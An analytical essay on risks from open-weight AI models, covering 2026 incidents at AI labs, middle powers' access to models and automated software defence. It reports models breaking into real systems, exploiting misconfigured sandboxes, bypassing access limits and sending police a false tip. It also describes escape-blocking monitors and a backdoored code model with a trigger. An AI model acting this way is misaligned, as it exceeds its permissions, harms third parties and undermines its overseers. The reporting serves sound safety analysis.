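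Finally, q depends on defence. To cause a catastrophe, a user has to attempt one, be able to carry it out, and get past everyone trying to prevent it. If better defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, q falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. But the risk would return to its earlier level if the number of users also grew a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million.

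### Users who mean no harm

Few people want to destroy civilisation, but many would skip a precaution to save time or money. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring AI agents adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. A small team with a tight budget can skip monitoring, and most of the time nothing bad will happen.

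Such a team might download a model, turn it into a group of agents and tell them to build a better model. The agents need papers and code, so the team gives them internet access. Nobody isolates the agents' machines, reads their logs or tests the new model for dangerous abilities. An agent might break into another organisation's computer to get data it lacks. The team might also train and publish a model without noticing that it has a serious fault.

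If an agent running on an open-weight model escaped, it could also download another copy of its weights from a public site, so turning off the original machine might not stop it. None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 appears to have gone this far. But current open-weight models ignore instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the large companies' precautions can't prevent such a catastrophe because they protect only the companies' own systems, while people all over the world will run powerful open models, many with few precautions or none. The essay supports open-source software in general and opposes regulating open-source AI for now, but says there is no existing plan for this danger.

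### What went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams, monitoring systems and strong commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Even so, both had models act outside their limits several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI reported that it had suspended staff access to a model it had trained for long tasks. A small group of staff had used the model and seen new kinds of failure that the company's usual tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

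At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards, and the models had instructions to attack as part of the exercises.

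Human error explains only part of this. When Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but limited. The models kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they did. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely unless someone has asked for a cyberattack.

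OpenAI had its own accident when its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

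Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also reassigned some teams, which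 had to meet security standards before returning to their usual work.

Anthropic's new precautions included a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched the records of its recent internal tests for other escapes. It found that no model had broken out of the company's own isolated test environments. However, staff had set up several of these environments wrongly, and models had exploited the mistakes without compromising any outside system.

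OpenAI's precautions didn't prevent another failure in September, when an internal research model exploited a badly configured system to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent than earlier versions but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

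OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, without internet access. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That week, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

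*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes smaller failures. Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

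Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model than Mythos 5, was one of the models involved. IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that the model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

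### Would smaller developers do worse?

One could infer from these failures that thousands of developers with fewer resources would do worse. When an alarm goes off, OpenAI can call safety, security and research staff, while a team of four may have nobody available to respond. OpenAI was able to warn more than 100 organisations because it had records to search. A small team without records might never learn that its agents had broken into anything, so its accidents would be missing from public reports.

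OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. Few small teams could produce a safety case, and nobody would know if a team with downloaded weights didn't try.

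The other inference is that the greatest danger is inside a few closed laboratories. The most serious incidents involved Mythos 5 and unreleased models, which were more capable than anything people could download. The companies also run their models at a scale no small team can afford, and sometimes test them without safeguards. On this view, a government worried about accidents should inspect OpenAI and Anthropic before it restricts open weights.

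Which inference is stronger depends partly on how much more harm an accident with a more capable model would do. Suppose a large laboratory does 1,000 long agent runs a month, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape, for an average of one escape a month. If 1,000 small teams each do ten runs a month with a 1 in 100 chance, they will average 100 escapes a month. The small teams then cause more total harm unless the laboratory's escape is at least 100 times as harmful as each of theirs. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for small teams.

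The risk also depends on timing. Open-weight models have recently been about six to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so a downloadable model might match June's Mythos 5 around the turn of the year. Small teams would then have the abilities that Anthropic failed to contain during testing. By then they could copy the companies' precautions, and the simplest one, keeping agents off the internet, needs no special skill. But a team whose agents need the web for research has an obvious reason to leave them connected.

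A closed model is also easier to stop, because no one can halt every copy of a downloaded model. OpenAI said in November that it could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Some people expect closed models to be far enough ahead to counter any harm done with open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has suggested that by 2028 governments might have an "army of superintelligences" able to find any terrorist group that used an open-weight model to make a biological weapon, though he said he wasn't confident of this. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that closed models aren't far enough ahead, since models can already help with some biological weapons work and no such army exists. It adds that Kokotajlo's answer seems to depend on governments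 watching nearly everyone who uses open models.

### Surveillance, and defence as an alternative

To show what very intensive surveillance might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Surveillance within each state might stop individuals, but he thinks some vulnerabilities would also require a global authority that could make states cooperate.

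These remedies could themselves cause a catastrophe, as Bostrom acknowledges. A surveillance system could protect a dictator from rebellion, and a world government controlled by the wrong people might never allow an alternative. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of falling to a tyrant whom nobody could remove, the chance over a century would be 63%. At 0.1% a year, it would be almost 10%. These remedies make sense only if they prevent more risk than they create, and people know as little about this yearly chance as they do about q.

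Bostrom's claim is more limited than critics sometimes suggest. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his remedies, points out that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions, but doesn't say this is true today. In his paper, Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He warns against waiting for proof of a threat, because a surveillance system takes years to build and there might be only days of warning. He considers building one and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that even this might make oppression more likely.

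Open weights make the surveillance problem harder. To see how people use downloaded models, a government would have to watch what they do on their own machines. If the most dangerous models stay closed, a few companies can monitor use on their servers. Bostrom recommends a similar approach for biology. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. Opponents of open release can therefore argue that restricting a few models now would reduce the pressure for mass surveillance later. Supporters can answer that this would give those few companies, and the governments that oversee them, a great deal of power.

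Supporters of d/acc, Buterin's programme for speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies, would rather make the world harder to devastate, for example with better air filters and vaccines. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes good and cheap enough, so the world could become safe from a particular threat without a panopticon. This could happen even if all three parts of his default condition stayed the same, with states no better at policing and people's motives unchanged.

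Defence can limit the damage from each attack as well as stop attacks. Suppose one successful release of a pathogen would devastate civilisation today, but with better filters, tests and vaccines it would take three in the same year. With 10,000 users and a q of 1 in 100,000, the yearly chance of devastation falls from 9.5% to about 0.015%. With a million users it barely changes, from almost 100% to 99.7%, because there would be about ten successful releases a year. Limiting damage is therefore very valuable while successful attacks are rare, but it can't replace preventing them if they become common.

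Buterin has acknowledged that timing is also a problem for d/acc, because defences may take decades to build. Bostrom thinks even a little extra time can help, but he doubts that speeding up defence would be enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. He suggests that nuclear weapons may be one case where no protective technology is possible.

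## Would open models let smaller states keep up?

Open models would help smaller states defend their systems and do useful research. They would also make those states less vulnerable if the US government cut off their access to American models, as it briefly did in June 2026. They would help much less with building a frontier model, because these states mainly lack computing power. The question matters most to middle powers, states with real technical capacity but no leading AI laboratory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars still disagree about which states the term covers.

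### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

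The order was an export control. 赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, recounts Bloomberg's reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, citing an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic believed a jailbreak of Fable 5 had triggered the order. In a demonstration the company saw, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a press report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

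The government eased the order in late June, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, which at first sent some ordinary coding and debugging requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

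Z.ai began selling GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. It had presumably planned the release beforehand, but it promised "no regional limits" in the announcement, as SemiAnalysis notes. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found nine companies renting out the model by 17 June, most for less than a third of the price of Opus. A customer who lost Fable 5 on Friday could rent a weaker replacement by the following Wednesday, or download and keep it if they had enough hardware.

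European politicians called the American power to end access a "kill switch". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight (Fortune, 2026). But the immediate harm was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was still on sale and that most European work didn't need the strongest model. It also suggested that the government might have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it. That would make the order less of an attack on allies, though a foreign hospital that relied on the model would have lost it either way.

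### Building a frontier model

Downloading a frontier model's weights does not give a state the ability to train the next one. If a laboratory trains a model in three months, a state using the same methods and one hundredth as many chips would need 25 years to do the same.

Competing at the frontier of AI is very expensive. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power, according to AI Frontiers. Each monthly payment is roughly what the Indian government set aside in 2024 for five years of its national AI programme. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and AI Frontiers judged Meta's models still weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anton Leicht, who studies middle powers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Import Imperatives* that the target keeps moving, and that the most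 ambitious middle-power projects promise to reach the capacity America had the year before.

Most national AI programmes make more sense as ways to train engineers and serve languages that American companies neglect than as attempts to keep up with the leaders in AI. Switzerland's public universities published the Apertus model in 2025 with its training data and code, so that anyone could study how they had built it. South Korea's government chose five teams that year to compete to build national models. India subsidises chips for its startups, the United Arab Emirates publishes the Falcon models, and France has Mistral, a private company that publishes some of its weights. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10% to 30% more, and describes the extra cost as an insurance premium.

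Leicht would keep such programmes small. He fears that a government which has spent a few hundred million on a national champion will wait too long to admit failure and will push its businesses and offices to use a worse product. His example is French civil servants, who he says spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log in to an approved video service before giving up and phoning instead.

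A state can fine-tune an open-weight model for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, but it would still depend on someone else to publish the next base model.

Several middle powers could also build a model together. By July 2026 Leicht himself was proposing that a group of allied democracies do this for around $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's planned investment for 2026, so it might still not be enough to reach the frontier.

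If the group published its weights, it would also face American opposition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht imagined an allied developer that stayed four months behind American companies and released everything. The United States would then have four months to prepare for each new danger before terrorists and hostile states had the same model, and its companies would have the same four months to earn back their spending. *The Future's Not Set*, a blog post by guywj, objects to the price. It suggests that the same states first pool their bargaining power to negotiate access, so that if the coalition fell apart, they would find out before spending $500 billion.

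Another proposal would have the United States lead the joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied public-private partnership that would get the most advanced chips first and later pass them on to licensed bodies in the participating states. According to the paper, this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Members would share in a frontier model, but their access would depend on the United States even more than it does now.

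### Research with a hundredth of the computing power

A state can do valuable research without building a frontier model. Suppose it has one hundredth of a leading laboratory's computing power and an open-weight model that is half as productive as the laboratory's own. If research output is proportional to both:

state's output ÷ laboratory's output = 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200

Work that takes the laboratory a day would take the state 200 days. The "half as productive" figure is a reasonable guess. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long and very difficult programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26, according to 赵, although the two scored almost the same on an easier test.

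Computing power accounts for much more of this gap than the model does. If the laboratory gave the state its best model for free, the state's share would rise only from 1/200 to 1/100. Open weights make a bigger difference when the alternative is a poor model. If a state lost access to American models and had to use a national one that was a tenth as productive as the laboratory's best, it would have a share of 1/1,000, and an open-weight model would multiply its output by five.

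One two-hundredth of a very large research effort can still be a lot of research. Anthropic's contract with xAI alone is worth $15 billion a year, and a hundredth of that is $150 million. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study cost about $18,000, so a state with $150 million could pay for over 8,000 projects of that size, or the equivalent of about 4,000 if its agents were half as productive. The state would run out of people to check the results long before it ran out of computing power.

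That would be enough to test the safety of models a government wants to use, look for flaws in national software, or study locally important crops and diseases that no large company is working on. The state can benefit from this work without matching the laboratory, as long as nobody else would have done it.

Diminishing returns also make the gap smaller than 1/200. Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the hundredth experiment tends to teach them less than the first. Agents in large groups tend to duplicate each other's work. Some experiments also have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, however many chips are available. One simple way to represent this is to suppose that useful results grow with effort raised to some power α, where α = 1 means no diminishing returns:

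| α | State's results as a share of the laboratory's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/200 |
| 0.7 | About 1/41 |
| 0.5 | About 1/14 |
| 0.3 | About 1/5 |

Nobody knows the right value of α, and it surely differs between fields. The state can also use whatever the laboratory publishes, which narrows the gap further.

In some cases, though, the formula overstates how well the state would do. A weaker model may never solve a problem that a stronger one can, however long it runs. A small result is worth little if the prize goes to whoever finishes first, as with a patent. And a laboratory can use its research to build better models, which then do more research. If the laboratory's computing power doubles and the state's stays the same, the state goes from having 1/200 as much as the laboratory to 1/400. Even with α at 0.5, its share of useful results would fall from about 1/14 to 1/20.

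### Defending national systems

Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, part of India's Observer Research Foundation, argues that building cyber defence on open models may be the only realistic option for most states in the near term. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to roughly 150 organisations, which it approved in consultation with the American government, and most developing countries had no way to apply. Anyone defending a hospital in Nairobi or a payments system in Jakarta from an attack would have to use whatever was publicly available. Rich allies waited too, with the European Union getting access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, according to AI Frontiers.

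Yadav's main example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused. That shows an open model can handle this work, but Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and plenty of engineers. The hospital in Nairobi probably has neither. A national or regional team could run the model for it, and Yadav suggests that states pool their capacity for testing models.

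Most states can also buy ordinary closed models, so "only" is too strong while those remain on sale. But the June order showed that a state relying on them for national defence could lose them in an afternoon, possibly during an attack.

How good a defender's model must be depends on the attacker. Criminals mostly use models that anyone can download or buy, so a defender with the best open-weight model is about level with many of them. A foreign intelligence service may have an unreleased model, and a state that relies on open models would be behind it by at least the usual lag. For this reason, Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a state needs AI at least as good as its adversaries'.

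Smaller states can probably afford to run the model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that each attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46, so a government could rehearse an attack of that size 1,000 times for $46,000. But someone then has to fix the weaknesses the rehearsals reveal, often on old machines in offices with no security staff. A state that can't do this will gain little from any model, open or closed.

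### Bargaining power

A state is harder to threaten with the loss of American models if it has an alternative. Suppose American models are worth 100 units a year to a country's economy, an open-weight model that it runs itself would be worth 80, and a weak national model 20. If the country lost American access, it would lose 20 units a year if it could switch to the open-weight model, but 80 if it had only the national model, and it might make large concessions to avoid the larger loss.

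Leicht distinguishes three risks for a state that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, ration supply because computing power is short, or cut the state off. Open weights are a good protection against price rises, but they help with rationing and cut-offs only if the state also has chips on its own territory or in a country it trusts.

He would still have governments rely mainly on American models, under long-term agreements that they negotiate with several suppliers for their whole economies. They would also have secure data centres for military uses and keep a developer such as Mistral in reserve. He called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility. The June order was far narrower, but Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, thinks it badly damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad.

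Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should compete to make the best use of frontier AI in their governments and economies. Ball was working for OpenAI by July, and OpenAI would profit if states followed this advice. The advice is also sound for open-weight models, because a country whose hospitals and tax offices know how to use AI can switch models more easily. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that sided with the United States from a position of strength, by becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

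Smaller states can have other sources of bargaining power that do not depend on open weights. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or the machines and materials needed to produce them, and AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could build data centres that American companies would not want to lose. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool whatever needs scale and keep control of how they use it, starting with areas such as health care and transport where reliability matters more than price. Tran (2026) suggests in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some of them could act as brokers between Washington and Beijing. A state can do this only while both sides want something from it, and it could lose that position by accepting one side's models for its most sensitive systems.

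### Depending on Chinese weights

For now, open models are mostly Chinese. Leicht told Axios that for some purposes they would be "an attractive back-up", and that states could use them with fairly little risk because the weights are open (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). A state can run them on machines that no Chinese company can reach. It may not need American chips either, since GLM-5.2 reportedly runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei (James, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, 2026).

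One danger is that a developer could train a model to write sound code nearly all the time but leave an opening for attackers when a prompt contains a certain phrase or the name of a certain ministry. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built such a model as an experiment. It wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted flaws when it was 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior. A state that tested such a model without knowing the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

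Keeping the model off the internet stops it from sending secrets abroad, but it doesn't help if engineers copy the model's faulty code into a power station's software. They would have to check the code with other tools, ideally including a model from a different country. American models could also contain hidden flaws, and a foreign government can't examine the weights of a closed one. The risk is therefore as much a reason to use several suppliers as to avoid Chinese ones.

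The other danger is that the supply of Chinese open models stops. Beijing could cut it off with the export limits it was reportedly considering in July, and Washington could do so with sanctions. Uren recounts that a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly copying American models by distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". American sanctions could deter the hosting companies that smaller states would need from running Kimi K3, though existing copies of the model would remain. Leicht doubts that China will keep publishing models once other countries depend on them.

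A state that stops receiving new open weights can still run the models it has, so it falls behind gradually, whereas a state that is cut off from a closed service loses the model at once. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a state that gets no new model for a year falls behind by a further factor of about six. It would have some months to find another source. There are a few, including gpt-oss and Reflection AI's Beam from the United States and Mistral's models from France, though switching might mean accepting a weaker model.

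### Limiting the frontier instead

Some people who work on AI safety think middle powers should press for an international limit on advanced AI instead of trying to catch up. They argue that if AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage will grow and states that start behind will stay behind. Those states would also suffer from any catastrophe the leaders caused, without having had a say in the risks they took. On this view, a few more months' access to a good open-weight model is worth little compared with stopping the race.

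A limit on AI capabilities would also help smaller states catch up. If the leading companies stopped at today's level, open-weight developers four to seven months behind could reach it in about that time, if the rules allowed it. But a government enforcing the limit would probably restrict the strongest open weights too, for fear that people would train published models past it. A state might have to choose between a limit and open access to models near the frontier.

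The difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree. The safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers begin without them. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits both organisations with being honest about what this would take. As he reads it, the plan includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Threatening sabotage would also risk the access and protection that many of these states get from the United States.

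*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes starting with the United States and China. They would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council, and other states with significant power over AI development might join later. This is a more realistic view of who has to consent, but most middle powers would have to live with terms they did little to shape. Those that make chips or chip-making machines would have the best chance of a seat on the council.

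Forethought, a research organisation, published a plan whose author is also pessimistic about smaller states catching up but recommends nearly the opposite. The author expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99% of the world's output. The United States isn't certain to beat China, so it needs its allies now, and they should help it in return for a share of the benefits. They have to make that deal early, because they would have much less to offer once the United States had won.

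## Which defensive research would gain most from cheap automation?

Cheap automation would help most with defensive work on software, especially proving programs correct and repairing flaws. Computers can check much of this work, many agents can do it in parallel, and the results can be distributed online. Air disinfection, vaccines and hardware for verifying treaties may protect people just as well, but agents can't do much to speed up the factories, trials and negotiations these depend on. Even in software, the people who must check and accept repairs are already overloaded.

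### Four criteria

Four things determine how much a defensive project gains when an extra agent costs far less than an extra expert.

Defensive research gains more from cheap automation when a computer can check the results. If a program can tell a good answer from a bad one in seconds, it doesn't matter that 999 attempts in a thousand fail. But the project is limited by expert time when an expert has to read every attempt.

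Defensive research should gain more from automation when many agents can work on it separately. A thousand agents can each examine a different part of a program, but they can't finish a two-year safety study in a day.

People should be able to use the product without slow physical or institutional steps, such as building a factory or getting a regulator's approval.

The work should also be of little use to attackers. Designing a better face mask meets this criterion, but a list of unrepaired software flaws is as useful to a criminal as to a maintainer.

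A project can fail all four and still be worth paying for, because they measure only how much automation would add.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

The largest test of automatic repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

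The systems did less well at repairing real flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25 of these, of which the systems patched 12. When security engineers checked the real flaws the systems found, some turned out not to matter, either because maintainers had already fixed them or because the projects did not treat them as security problems (Woeste, *Hack to the Future*).

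A computer can confirm a flaw by running an input that crashes the program, but it can't confirm a repair so easily. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simple repair agents and had people review the patches that passed every automatic test. The reviewers found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57 were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and one gave images the wrong colours at their edges. The agents' model use cost about $341. The review took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour would cost about $8,000, more than 20 times as much.

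In the contest, about 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, but two other teams got less than a third right. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a later review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. Choosing among patches from several systems reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

SecurityBrief UK reported that Google's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in about six months. In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that finds flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Maintainers now get a tested patch with the bug report. But Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, say that Google engineers still review proposed patches during the trial period, and that the service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs.

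Repair does worst on the fourth criterion because repair systems prove that a flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it, which an attacker can use to start building an exploit. Attackers can also use the systems themselves, since the contest teams have published them.

Deployment depends on the customer. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of power, water and health systems were slower to take part. Theori, which came third in the contest, had agreements with fewer than five of these operators. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission.

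### The people who receive the reports

The number of published software flaws reached 88,601 by 29 October 2026, 125% more than at the same point in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers. Many of these flaws are in open-source projects, which depend mostly on unpaid volunteers.

One of the best-documented cases of security reports overloading a maintainer is curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

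Better AI has not reduced the work of reviewing vulnerability reports. In 2025 curl received many reports of flaws that didn't exist, which an experienced maintainer could reject. Most reports now describe something real, and in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says the better ones take longer to assess, from hours to days each. He cites a company's example of a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would cost about $128,000.

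Anthropic's scanning service shows both the value of such reports and the work they create for maintainers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used it to find the most serious flaw in curl for a long time. In November, the company sent curl 45 more reports in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged 5 to be security flaws, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. Maintainers still can't safely ignore such reports, because the next one might describe a flaw as serious as the one found in September.

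Anthropic has the same shortage of reviewers. By October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, so maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

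Since 26 October, curl has handled minor and medium flaws in public so more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but says the maintainers could no longer cope. Other projects are struggling too. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, those running large projects estimated that almost a third of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

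Paying people to check AI bug reports before maintainers receive them seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 reports for six projects. Seven researchers confirmed each problem and worked out a solution before contacting the maintainers, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Projects had patched a far smaller share of Project Glasswing's reports by May. However, the six projects in the trial all had support from a GitHub security fund and may have been unusually well organised.

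A shared team could do this checking for many projects. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, in which companies contribute engineers and money to a common response team. One of its users, the security company Chainguard, has collected over 40,000 AI findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard says the bottleneck is disclosure rather than writing fixes. Many of its findings affect only old versions of programs, which people still run even though maintainers fixed the problems years ago. Another million dollars would now probably protect more people if spent on reviewers and upgrades than on more scanning.

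### Proofs and safer languages

Formal verification could avoid much of the reviewing. A programmer writes a specification of exactly what a program must do, and a person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program does it. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to read a proof that passes, however many attempts failed before it.

Formal verification is rare because it takes so much labor. Researchers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, including the time to build their tools. At that rate, a proof for curl's 185,000 lines would take about 425 person-years. AI could reduce that labor, as OpenAI's machine-checked Navier-Stokes proof suggests. Unlike a theorem, though, a program changes every week, so its proof would need regular updates.

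A proof also guarantees only the properties in its specification. If the specification leaves out how long an operation takes, a verified program may still reveal a password through its timing. People therefore still have to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The method best suits small components that many others rely on, such as encryption code, and it gives attackers almost no help.

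A program written in C can accidentally read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Rewriting old C code in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, aims to automate this translation and match the quality of a skilled programmer's work.

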